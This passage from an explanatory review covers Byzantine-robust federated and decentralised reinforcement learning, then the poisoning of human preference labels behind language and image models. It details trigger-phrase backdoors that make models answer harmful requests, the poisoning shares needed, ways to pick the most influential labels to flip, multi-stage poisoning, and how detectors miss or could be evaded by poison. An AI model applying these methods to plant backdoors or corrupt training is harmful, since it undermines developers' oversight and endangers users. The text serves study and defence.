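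These figures leave out the constants, which are much less favourable. With 3 faulty agents out of 10 and 1,000 trajectories each, the theorem's upper bound on the squared gradient length after long training is about 60 times the bound for a single agent. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that joining such a group is worthwhile. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the gradient is zero at a local optimum too.

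Fan and colleagues got more encouraging results in experiments with ten agents, three of them faulty, on three simulated control tasks. The faulty agents sent random numbers, took random actions, or multiplied their true gradient by −2.5. The last attack makes a plain average of the gradients small and points it in the wrong direction, because 7 − 3 × 2.5 = −0.5. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, two methods without a filter did worse with these ten agents than with one, and random actions stopped them from learning at all. FedPG-BR performed about as well as with ten honest agents.

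In a further test, the three faulty agents knew how the filter worked and colluded to send gradients just within their estimate of its limit. FedPG-BR did only slightly worse and still clearly outperformed a single agent. This test is better evidence than the random attacks, but it covers only one strategy for evading the filter.

The server also has to collect its own trajectories to refine the policy between rounds. This is easy in a simulator, but in the hospital example the coordinator would need patients of its own.

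### Batches of very different sizes

FedPG-BR assumes that every agent contributes the same amount of data. In practice, one hospital may have thousands of patients with a condition and another only one, yet the trimmed mean gives both hospitals' averages the same weight. Suppose 30 of 100 agents have 10,000 rewards each, the other 70 have one each, σ = 1 and up to ten agents may be faulty. By Chen and colleagues' analysis, the trimmed mean's error is of order 0.2, although any one of the large honest batches would give an error of about 0.01. Weighting agents by batch size would use the data better, but a faulty agent could then falsely claim a billion rewards and determine the result.

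In Chen and colleagues' estimator, COW, the server puts a margin of error around each agent's reported average, which shrinks with the square root of the agent's batch size. The server then finds the largest group of agents whose ranges all share at least one point. With high probability, every honest agent's range contains the true average, so this group has at least n − f members. A faulty agent that claims a huge batch gets a narrow range, so it can join the group only by reporting a value close to the honest ones.

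The second safeguard caps each batch's weight. The server finds the (2f + 1)-th largest batch, counts every larger batch as if it were that size, and then takes the weighted average of the group. In the example, the cap is 10,000, so all the large batches keep their full weight. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is below 0.01. With the theorem's constants, the guarantee is about 0.13.

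The cap wastes honest data, but Chen and colleagues proved that some waste is unavoidable. Suppose three agents estimate the average reward for compliments, and one of them may be faulty. Two report a million replies each, with averages of 0.6 and 0.5, and the third has only 25 replies. One of the large batches must be false, and the only way to tell which is to compare them with the third agent's data. But the third agent's average has a standard error of about 0.16, which is too large to tell reliably whether the true average is 0.6 or 0.5, and this would be so even if the honest large batch had infinitely many replies.

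### Exploring with the same policy

In live learning, the server can prevent uneven batches. In each episode of Chen and colleagues' online algorithm, all honest agents follow the same policy, so they visit each state about equally often. An agent requests an update only when its count for some state-action pair has doubled, which keeps the number of updates logarithmic in the number of episodes. The server limits how many requests it accepts from each agent so that faulty agents can't overwhelm it.

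Over T episodes, the regret per honest agent is of order

(1/√n + ε) · H²·S·√(A·T)

ignoring logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. With 100 agents, a faulty share of 10% doubles this bound. The bound still grows only with √T, whereas Kapoor and colleagues' lower bound for a single learner with a constant share ε of corrupted rewards grows with ε·T. The difference again comes from knowing which agent sent what.

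The algorithm requires n ≥ 3f + 1 because COW needs data from at least 2f + 1 agents and the f faulty ones may send nothing. A trusted aggregator without a deadline has the same requirement.

With stored data, the server can't control what the agents explored. Chen and colleagues' offline version also tolerates faulty agents as long as they make up less than a third of the total. Its loss shrinks as the agents supply more data, except for the part caused by situations that too few honest agents have recorded. Both versions work on tables of states and actions. The paper contains no experiments, and Chen and colleagues left extending the method to neural networks for future work.

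### Policy gradients without a server

In *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024) removed the trusted server, which is a single point of failure. They first designed ByzPG, a version that keeps the server and tolerates any share of faulty agents below one half. ByzPG assumes only that the variance of honest gradients is limited, whereas FedPG-BR needs a strict limit on every honest gradient's error.

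Without a server, each agent filters the gradients and updates its own copy of the policy. A faulty agent can send different gradients to different agents, which can make the copies drift apart. The decentralised version, DecByzPG, adds a second step in which each agent sends all its updated parameters to every other agent, and the agents move their copies closer together. Each exchange at least halves the largest distance between the copies, so ten exchanges reduce it by a factor of at least 1,000. The copies don't need to match exactly.

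DecByzPG requires fewer than a quarter of the agents to be faulty, which is stricter than the 3f + 1 rule for exact agreement. Its guarantee may leave out a small share of the honest agents. The following table gives the number of trajectories per agent for a target gradient length of u = 0.1, relative to the best known rate for one agent and ignoring constants.

| Group | Trajectories per agent |
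| --- | --- |
| One agent alone | 1 |
| 13 honest agents | 0.08 |
| 13 agents, 3 faulty, with a server | 0.21 |
| 13 agents, 3 faulty, without a server | 1.69 |

With a fixed share of faulty agents, the number of trajectories grows as 1/u⁴ as the target becomes stricter, compared with 1/u³ for the best single-agent method. In theory, an agent could therefore do better alone. If the number of faulty agents stays fixed while the group grows, their share shrinks and cooperation becomes worthwhile again.

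Jordan and colleagues simulated groups of 13 agents, 3 of them faulty, on two control tasks. The faulty agents took random actions, sent large random gradients, or chose gradients that cancelled the honest ones. Under all three attacks, DecByzPG learned faster than a single agent and almost as fast as an unprotected group that nobody attacked. Random actions had hardly any effect on the unprotected group in the easier task, which suggests that surviving this attack on a simple task is weak evidence of robustness.

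### Bandits on a network

Agents that face a bandit problem can learn without reaching agreement. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) considers agents that all have the same arms but can exchange data only with their neighbours on a network. Its algorithm, DeMABAR, builds on BARBAR and also works in epochs. At the end of each epoch, each agent collects its neighbours' average rewards for each arm and takes their trimmed mean.

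DeMABAR tolerates any share of faulty neighbours below one half, provided the agents know an upper limit on that share. A faulty neighbour may tell one agent that an arm is good and another that it is bad, but this does little harm because each agent acts as its own trusted aggregator and agents need not choose the same arm. An agent uses data only from its immediate neighbours, since a faulty neighbour could alter any messages it passed on.

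For each inferior arm with gap Δ, an agent's regret is of order

log²T / ((1 − 2ε)·v·Δ)

plus a term that depends on the least connected agents. Here ε is the share of faulty neighbours, and v is roughly the number of agents who share data, including the agent itself. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) reflects the data lost to trimming. It is 1.25 when 10% of the neighbours are faulty, 2 at 25% and 5 at 40%. A lower bound by Zhu and colleagues contains the same factor, but with log T in place of log²T.

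The extra logarithm matters in small networks. A good bandit algorithm working alone has regret of order log T/Δ. Ignoring constants, DeMABAR's bound is lower only if (1 − 2ε)·v exceeds log T. For a million rounds and 30% faulty neighbours, v must be at least 35. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with two faulty agents on a small network, DeMABAR had the lowest regret, but agents running Tsallis-INF alone did about as well.

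Cooperation also helps against an adversary that corrupts rewards before the agents receive them. A single learner can't avoid a loss of order C, where C is the total corruption. DeMABAR's bound doesn't depend on C if the adversary can reach no more of each agent's neighbours than the filter allows for. Otherwise, the bound includes a term proportional to C divided by the number of agents who share data.

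### When honest agents have different rewards

All these methods assume that honest agents have the same reward function. The honest agents' reports then differ only by chance, so a report far from the others is suspicious. But in a team, each agent may have its own reward, and the aim may be to maximise the average over the honest agents. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can always recover this average if even one agent may be faulty.

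Consider four agents with constant rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, one of which may be faulty but still follows the protocol perfectly. The average reward of the honest agents is 3 if agent 1 is faulty and 2 if agent 4 is faulty. Agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same answer, which is wrong in at least one case. A trusted server would receive the same reports in both cases, so it could not reliably compute the average either.

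An agent can follow every rule and still be faulty if it misreports its reward. For example, an agent whose true reward is 2 could claim a reward of 4 throughout and behave exactly like an honest agent whose reward is 4, so no consistency test can distinguish the two.

Hairi and colleagues therefore consider a weaker goal, a weighted average of only the honest agents' rewards, in which the weights may differ and some may be zero. For a single number, trimming achieves this because the trimmed mean lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

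Learning the values of states is harder, since each agent keeps adjusting its estimates to its own rewards. Hairi and colleagues had every agent take the trimmed mean of all the agents' parameters before each update. They proved that with one parameter, the honest agents' estimates converge to one another if fewer than a third of the agents are faulty (n ≥ 3f + 1), though the common estimate may keep drifting. In a simulated task with ten agents, two of them faulty, the method did best overall against three attacks. Agents that used Krum agreed closely, but on inaccurate values, probably because Krum adopts one agent's parameters, which is a poor summary when honest agents differ.

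Even the weaker goal can leave out many honest agents. Suppose agents 1 to 4 have rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 4, respectively, and again one may be faulty. The result must be between 1 and 2 if agent 4 is faulty, and between 2 and 4 if agent 1 is faulty. The two middle agents can't distinguish these cases, so the result has to be exactly 2. But if agent 4 is faulty, a weighted average of 1, 2 and 2 equals 2 only if agent 1 has no weight, so only two of the three honest agents contribute to the result.

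In general, if a system allows for f faulty agents, no algorithm can guarantee positive weight to more than h − f of the h honest agents. With ten agents, three of them faulty, that is four of the seven honest agents. Honest agents can lose their influence even when nobody is lying, because the system still allows for f faulty agents. Suppose ten honest users rate the chatbot's compliments, seven at +1 and three at −1, for a true average of 0.4. A system that allows for three liars has to return +1, because the three critics might be the liars. If all ten users rate the plain greeting at 0.5, the chatbot will keep giving compliments, although the greeting has the higher average.

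## Poisoning the human preference labels behind a language model

In the last example, users rated each opener with a number. Developers of language models usually ask raters to compare two answers instead, because comparisons are easier to collect than scores. Such a label has only two possible values, so an attacker can't exaggerate it to give it more weight, but a filter for extreme values can't catch a false one either. The total budget C here counts both the labels the attacker adds and those it flips.

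### From comparisons to rewards

Under the Bradley-Terry model from the first section, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B). Suppose 100 honest raters compare the two answers and 80 prefer A. The reward model fits these votes best when it predicts a probability of 0.8, which requires

r_A − r_B = ln(80/20) = 1.39

The votes determine only this difference. Adding 5 to both rewards would leave every prediction unchanged.

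If 80 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the difference in reward between them is 1.39. An attacker who flips one vote for A reduces the difference to 1.32. Ten flips reduce it to 0.85, and 31 flips give B the higher reward. With five raters who split four to one, the difference also starts at 1.39, but a single flip reduces it to 0.41.

Many pairs of answers have only one label. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which one person wrote each prompt and chose between two answers. Fitting a single label on its own would push the difference between the two answers' rewards towards infinity. Training therefore usually limits how large the rewards can grow, and the model has to rely on features that many answers share. As a result, a flipped label also affects answers that the attacker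 never touched. If it marks a rude answer as better than a polite one, other rude answers also get slightly higher rewards.

### Using the labels directly

In the usual two-stage method, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model before this training. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives answer y a probability proportional to

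π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relation to skip the reward model. It puts the expression for r(y) into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model itself on the labels, by minimising

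−log σ( β·log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )

The language model thus acts as its own reward model. Suppose the reference model gives both answers in the 80-to-20 example the same probability. Fully fitting the votes then makes A four times as likely as B when β = 1, but 4¹⁰ times as likely, or about a million, when β = 0.1. A low β therefore gives the labels much more influence over behaviour. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that models trained with a lower β were also easier to poison.

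### Flipping labels and adding pairs

A dishonest rater, or an intruder with access to the stored data, can flip labels on existing pairs. Someone who contributes to a public dataset can add new pairs. To reverse a vote of 80 to 20, an attacker has to flip 31 labels or add 61. Flipping takes fewer labels because each flip removes a vote from one side and adds one to the other.

Adding preference pairs lets an attacker choose the subject, whereas an attacker who can only flip labels has to work with the answers already in the dataset. If no honest pair mentions a certain company, an attacker who can add pairs can insert a few that favour praise of it, and no honest labels will contradict them.

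A backdoor also exploits a gap in the honest data. The attacker adds a secret phrase to some prompts and reverses their preference labels, so that the model learns to behave differently when the phrase appears. The honest data never contains the phrase, so every label on prompts that contain it comes from the attacker. The model behaves normally in ordinary tests because they don't include the phrase.

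### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Rando and Tramèr tested a backdoor meant to make a model give harmful answers to any request that contains a trigger phrase. They altered part of Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, which has about 42,500 pairs of answers. The table lists how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the safer answer the higher score.

| Share of pairs poisoned | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the phrase |
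| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 43% |
| 4% | 74% | 30% |
| 10% | 74% | 27% |

About 212 flipped labels were enough to push the reward model's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. But the language model trained on its scores became reliably harmful only when 5% of the pairs, about 2,100, were poisoned. The threshold was the same for language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. An attack limited to one harmful topic worked at 3%, though it carried over poorly to other topics.

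RankPoison also flips labels, but to make answers longer. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, report that it lengthened answers noticeably without doing much damage to the model's behaviour on other prompts. Longer answers take more computation to generate, but lengthening them is a much milder goal than overriding safety training.

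In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead added pairs and used no secret phrase. Their attacker wanted the model to mention a particular company, organisation or group positively or negatively. They measured how often the reward model preferred the attacker's kind of answer to the answer that raters had originally chosen. Adding 2,000 pairs to a dataset of 44,000 raised this share from 22% to 88%. In a second dataset of 349,000 pairs, adding 3,500 raised it from 65% to 90%. The second result is less striking than it seems for an addition of only 1%, because the clean reward model already preferred the attacker's answers most of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed in either case.

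Baumgärtner and colleagues then used the reward model to train a language model by best-of-N. This method generates several answers to each prompt (32 in their tests) and trains the model on the one with the highest reward. In most of their experiments, one round at least doubled the frequency of the mentions the attacker wanted.

PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, compared many models under two kinds of attack, one that inserts chosen content and one that weakens a quality such as helpfulness. It reports that the effect grew log-linearly with the share of poisoned data. This usually means that going from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about as much effect as going from 1% to 2%, so the first few poisoned pairs do the most harm per pair. Variations of the trigger phrase that never appeared in training also activated the backdoors.

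Pathmanathan and colleagues attacked DPO with the same harmlessness data. Their best-known result is that flipping 0.5% of the pairs can be enough to poison the model. For this, the attacker needs a secret phrase and must first train a model on the honest data, then use it to pick the most influential pairs to flip. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, flipping the picked 0.5% gave a rating of 3.4, the same as flipping a random 4%, while flipping a random 0.5% gave only 2.3. After two passes, the picked pairs gave only 2.1, so success with so few pairs also depended on long training.

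On Mistral 7B, poisoning 1% of the labels worked far better than poisoning 0.5%. Without a secret phrase, the attacker had to flip about 25% of the labels even when choosing which ones to flip, and about 50% when flipping at random, for a similar effect. Pathmanathan and colleagues call flipping 25% impractical in a real setting.

### Why the reward model fails first

A reward model learns directly from the attacker's labels. In the next stage, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The attacker can no longer choose or label the answers, so the corrupted reward has an effect only if the language model produces the behaviour that the reward model learned to score highly from the attacker's labels.

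A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may rarely give the harmful answers that could earn a false reward. Suppose it gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, and training reuses the poisoned prompts, generating one answer to each per pass. On average, 212 poisoned prompts would then produce 0.2 harmful answers per pass, and 2,100 would produce about 2. If the model already gave harmful answers 5% of the time, 212 prompts would produce about 11.

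A small amount of poison also makes the reward model unreliable without making it consistently wrong. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, it prefers the harmful answer in 57% of the test pairs that contain the phrase, which is close to chance. At 5%, it does so in 72% of them, usually by a wider margin. Reinforcement learning needs a consistent difference in reward to learn from, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model cancels out small differences.

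Rando and Tramèr found some evidence that the quality of the signal matters more than the number of exposures. Two passes with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, even though they exposed the language model to more poisoned prompts (about 2,550, compared with 2,100).

DPO has no second stage to weaken the attack. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that this is why choosing which pairs to poison helped so much against DPO, whereas Rando and Tramèr gained no consistent advantage from choosing the most harmful pairs. But when the attacker chose pairs at random, attacking DPO also required poisoning 4% to 5% of the data, so removing the reward model didn't make training more vulnerable to an attacker who can't choose carefully.

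In the Best-of-Venom experiments, the second stage amplified the attack. The researchers had also put the attacker's answers into the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. As a result, the language model already produced some of the mentions the attacker wanted, and the reward model could select them. Using separate data for the two models reduced the effect.

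### How many added pairs are enough

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyzes how many preference pairs an attacker needs to add. The attacker knows everything about the training process and wants the final policy to match a target policy closely on all prompts. The analysis covers simple models where the reward, or the logarithm of an answer's probability, is a weighted sum of features plus a constant. It also assumes that the attacker can construct a pair of answers with any desired difference in features.

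With no honest data, very few pairs may be enough. For reward-model training with the usual penalty on differences from the reference model, the sufficient number is

λ · w² / 0.28

rounded up, where λ sets the strength of the limit on large rewards and w is the length of the list of feature weights that produces the target policy. If both equal 1, four pairs suffice.

With n honest pairs already in the dataset, the corresponding bound for single-turn answers is

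(λ · w² + 2 · n · w) / 0.28

With the same values of λ and w, this is about seven added pairs for every honest one, or roughly 300,000 for a dataset of 42,500. That many would be hard to hide, but the number is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough. If the honest data already favour the target policy, the attacker needs none. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, describe the result as showing that the attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the size of the dataset, but an upper bound can't establish how many are needed.

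Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound for DPO, but it shrinks as the number of pairs in the dataset, n, grows. With λ = 1 and a target policy whose weights are 10 units from those of the reference model, the attacker must add at least about 360 − n pairs. That is about 310 for a dataset of 50 pairs, but for a dataset of 1,000 the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

In the voting example, reversing an 80-to-20 majority takes 61 added votes, and reversing an 800-to-200 majority takes 601. The number needed grows in proportion to the honest votes because they all concern the same question. A hundred thousand honest votes on other questions that share no features with it would not change that number.

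Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack than reward-model training as the target moves further from the reference model. This comparison relies on the same lower bound, so it is informative only when the target is distant or the dataset is small. Their result doesn't contradict that of Pathmanathan and colleagues, whose attacker flipped well-chosen labels in a large dataset.

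### Choosing which labels to flip

Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who can only flip labels. Their method starts from the fact that, under the Bradley-Terry loss, flipping a label changes the push on the scores by the same amount whatever the scores are. In the first section's example, with a lead of 2 points, the honest label pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.12 and the flipped one pushes them together with a strength of 0.88, so the flip changes the push by 1. When the scores are equal, both strengths are 0.5, and the change is again 1. In DPO with the simple models that Nika and colleagues use, each flip likewise shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, whatever the model has learned so far.

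This turns the attack into a problem of adding vectors. The attacker calculates how strongly the honest data would push a model away from the target policy, then looks for the smallest set of label flips whose combined effect cancels that push. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Yang and colleagues offer a slower method that uses lattices to seek the smallest set, and a fast one that repeatedly picks the flip most closely aligned with the push still needed.

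Sometimes no set of flips works. If all the pairs in a dataset differ only in length, flipping them can't teach a model to be rude. Even when the right directions exist, the flips may be too weak. Suppose that no flip shifts the gradient by more than 1 unit. Ten flips can then cancel a push of at most 10 units, and only if they all point the same way. If the similarity between any two shifts is at most 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, the limit for ten flips is

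√(10 + 0.2 × 10 × 9) = 5.3

A defender could use this test to rule out every attack on a given target that flips up to ten labels, if the learner fits these simple models.

In a test on 50 pairs from a public dataset, both methods found all seven label flips in a planted attack. The lattice method took 0.7 seconds and the fast method about 0.0001 seconds. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, the poisoned policy was 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on honest labels.

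Yang and colleagues first chose the seven flips, 14% of the 50 labels, and then defined the target as the policy those flips would produce. The test therefore measures how well the methods recover a solution known to exist, not how much poison an attacker needs. An attacker with its own goal might need many more flips, or find that no number of flips is enough. In a neural network, the effect of a flip also changes during training, so the calculation no longer holds exactly.

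### Poison in more than one stage

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attackers with access to both the fine-tuning data and the preference labels. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

Poisoning only the fine-tuning data, by altering 2% of the refusal examples (about 90 of 4,500), made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the secret phrase. Preference training on honest labels, with either DPO or a reward model, then reduced this rate to almost zero. A developer who tested the finished model would probably conclude that the backdoor was gone.

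With DPO, the effects of poisoning both stages added up. The table gives the results for the smallest model. The percentages refer to different datasets, so the last column converts them into approximate numbers of examples, assuming about 42,500 preference pairs.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Harmful compliance | Poisoned examples in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
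| 4% | 0% | 0% | 180 |
| 0% | 1.5% | 93% | 640 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% | 450 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 61% | 300 |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and third rows as equal budgets of 1.5%, but the split attack used about 30% fewer examples and still did slightly better.

Neither attack worked alone against training with a reward model and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Rando and Tramèr also used. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs produced almost no harmful compliance, but adding 2% poison to the refusal examples made the attack succeed on the larger models. Even the combination failed on the smallest model. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning on the poisoned examples teaches the model to give harmful answers, and the corrupted reward model then keeps later training from removing them.

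The 5% attack failed on its own, whereas Rando and Tramèr's attack succeeded at 5%. They also included their poisoned examples in fine-tuning, though they state that the attack works without this. The two groups used different models, and Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning data included thousands of refusals, which may have made harmful answers rarer at the start of reinforcement learning.

The effect of poisoning also depended on the order of the training stages. An unpoisoned DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned reward-model training largely removed the backdoor before the reward model could preserve it. Poison introduced during DPO survived much better. If two attackers used different phrases and a prompt contained both, the phrase from the later stage had the stronger effect.

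### Half a percent or a quarter

Pathmanathan and colleagues' estimates of 0.5% and 25% come from the same dataset and training method, and differ mostly because the attacker's goal differs. An attacker who uses a secret phrase controls all the labels on prompts that contain it, even if those prompts are only 0.5% of the dataset. Without the phrase, the false labels compete with tens of thousands of honest labels on whether to prefer harmless answers. If honest raters split 80 to 20, flipping a random 25% of the labels only changes the split to 65 to 35. Random flips can't reverse the majority until they exceed 50%.

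Collecting more honest labels would reduce the attacker's share of the data, but honest raters still wouldn't use the phrase, so their labels wouldn't contradict the attacker's. Collecting them would help much more against an attack that doesn't rely on a phrase.

An attacker who chooses which pairs to corrupt needs only 0.5% of them, compared with 4% to 5% when the pairs are random. But choosing them requires the honest data and a model trained on it, which an ordinary rater doesn't have. A substitute model may not help, because the most influential 0.5% of pairs for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. The overlap between Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B was 22%.

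The training algorithm matters too. Choosing which pairs to poison made a large difference with DPO but not with a reward model and PPO. The large numbers in Nika and colleagues' bounds apply to another task, in which the attacker can only add pairs and must control the policy on every prompt. Much of the honest data may then work against the attacker.

### From experiments to deployed systems

The researchers in all these experiments poisoned copies of datasets and trained their own models. How easily an outsider could do the same depends on who supplies the labels. If 100 raters each label an equal share of the data, poisoning 5% of it requires five of them to collude and falsify everything they submit. To plant a backdoor, they must also be able to write prompts. Rando and Tramèr note that a developer could make the attack harder by having one person write the prompt and another choose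 between the answers.

Public datasets and user votes are more exposed. Rando and Tramèr warn that developers who automatically train on feedback from chat interfaces would be accepting labels from millions of untrusted people. They describe this as a possible attack route but give no example of an attack. User votes may have contributed to the sycophancy of the deployed GPT-4o update described in the first section, but OpenAI's explanation does not require an attacker.

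## Detecting and tolerating poisoned preference labels

A developer who collects preference labels from strangers can search for poisoned ones before training or use a training method that limits their harm. Searching is hard even with a clean reward model for comparison. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors on their own attack, BadReward, and each missed most of the poisoned data.

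### Honest labels on altered images

BadReward targets models that generate images from text. The attacker wants the trained model to show a chosen concept whenever a prompt contains a particular ordinary word. Two of the six goals were to show strawberries when the prompt contains "fruit" and to make CEOs bald.

The attacker submits pairs of images for labelling but doesn't control the labels. One image is a good picture of fruit without strawberries, and the other is a worse one. Raters honestly prefer the good picture, but the attacker has altered it in ways a person can hardly see, changing no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255. The encoder, a fixed network that turns images into features for the reward model, produces features like those of a picture with strawberries. The reward model then learns to give strawberries a high reward when the prompt mentions fruit. The attacker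 has to know which encoder the developer uses, which is plausible because many developers use public ones.

Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of a dataset of about 45,000 pairs. Before the attack, the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated strawberries for 6% of the fruit prompts. Afterward, it generated them for 90% when training used a reward model and for 97% with DPO. The attack failed to make the same model generate anime-style cats. The unpoisoned model had produced none in 256 attempts, so the corrupted reward probably had nothing to reinforce, as with the rarely generated harmful answers in the previous section.

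The poisoned pairs look normal to people. In a blind test of 120 pairs, raters preferred the altered image in 92% and flagged fewer than 1% as anomalous, so having other people relabel the pairs would confirm most of the labels.

Each detector gives every pair a score, with higher scores for more suspicious pairs. Detectors are commonly evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

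Two of the detectors used a reward model trained on clean data. One treated a low reward for the preferred image as suspicious, and the other a small difference between its reward and the rejected image's. Their AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.67. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pairs, they flagged 8.6% and 4.5% of the poisoned pairs. At that threshold, the second detector did slightly worse than flagging pairs at random, despite its higher AUROC. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, but a developer who wants to keep most of the honest data can use only the strict ones.

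With about 900 poisoned pairs among 44,900 clean ones, the better of these two detectors would remove 77 poisoned pairs and 2,245 clean ones. The poisoned share would fall from 2.0% to 1.9%.

The best of the six detectors measured how far the preferred image's features were from those of typical images. It had an AUROC of 0.81 and caught 23.8% of the poison at the same threshold. Duan and colleagues warn that even these results may overstate its performance, because different image generators produced the poisoned and clean images, and the detector may partly have picked up that difference.

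The reward scores probably failed because a clean reward model doesn't penalize strawberries. Before the attack, the two reward models in the study scored fruit pictures with strawberries higher than those without in 52% and 56% of cases. An image that the encoder represents as strawberries is still a good picture of fruit, so its reward needn't be low.

The attack altered images only to fool the encoder and the raters, so an attacker who knew about these detectors and tried to evade them might do even better.

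Safety filters on the finished model's output helped only when the attacker's goal was to produce unsafe images. One filter cut the share of images that showed blood from 62% to 4%, but did so by rejecting three quarters of all the images. For the other five goals, neither of the two filters tested lowered the frequency of the attacker's concept by more than 3 percentage points, because safety filters aren't designed to reject images such as a bald CEO.

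### Inspecting the reward model's features

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines the reward model's internal activity instead of its final score. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts this activity into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and a person can often recognise what each one represents, such as a refusal or discriminatory language.

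The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features. For each feature, they compared its total activity in the chosen answers with that in the rejected ones. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest differences for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating.

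The method then scores each preference pair. For each answer, it subtracts the activity of the unsafe features from that of the safe ones and divides by the answer's length. The pair's score is the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's result. A high score means that the label trains the reward model to prefer safe answers, and a low score means that it may do the opposite. To clean a dataset, Shi and colleagues discard the pairs with the lowest scores. They report that this improved the reward model's performance on safety tests.

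They also used the score for an attack, flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. This greatly reduced safety but hardly affected ordinary chat. The experiment doesn't test detection, because swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of a pair's score. The flipped pairs therefore move from the top of the list to the bottom, where the cleaning step would discard them first. An attacker trying to avoid detection would flip pairs with scores near zero, although each flip would probably do less damage.

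The method may work well against a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. The attacker has to label harmful answers as better, and those answers should activate the unsafe features whether or not the prompt contains a secret phrase. The method would probably miss an attacker who wants the model to praise a company, because the 32 features may not include one that responds to praise.

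### Agreement between reward models

Another way to filter labels is to train more than one reward model. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) uses two, each of which checks the pairs that the other selected as reliable. With 40% noise in the labels, the method improved the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points.

Agreement between two models helps filter out scattered errors because a wrong label usually contradicts what a model has learned from similar pairs, so both models are unlikely to learn it. But a backdoor is a consistent pattern that both can learn from the same data. Two reward models like the one Rando and Tramèr trained with 5% poisoned data would agree on many poisoned labels and keep them. The result at 40% noise concerns unreliable labels, not an attacker who knows about the filter, so the high noise level doesn't make it a stronger test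 of security.

### Tracing behaviour back to single labels

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example were missing, without retraining it. The calculation divides the gradient of the example's loss by the curvature of the training loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the data constrains the model's parameters.

The previous section's example had 80 votes for answer A and 20 for answer B. Each vote for B pulls the difference in reward down with a strength of 0.8, and each vote for A pulls it up with a strength of 0.2. The curvature is 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16. Removing one vote for B should raise the difference by 0.8/16 = 0.05, and removing one vote for A should lower it by 0.2/16 = 0.0125. Retraining gives changes of 0.051 and 0.013, close to these estimates.

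A developer needs a small set of trusted comparisons to find bad labels. The influence function identifies the training labels whose removal would make the model agree more closely with this set. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the method can detect complex biases in labellers and help non-experts label more like experts.

Unlike most biased labellers, an attacker would try to hide from a detector. If the trusted set contains no prompts with the secret phrase, labels that affect only the model's responses to such prompts look harmless, because they barely change its performance on the trusted set. Conversely, honest labels can look harmful when labellers disagree. All 20 votes for B have the same influence, so the calculation can't distinguish an honest minority from 20 liars.

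### Why corrections for random noise don't stop an attacker

If detection fails, the developer has to train on data that still contain false labels. Many training methods already allow for noisy labels, but most of them assume that the errors are random. One of these is rDPO, a variant of DPO that Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024. It assumes that each label flips with a known probability p. If a share q of the observed votes favours answer A, the corrected share is

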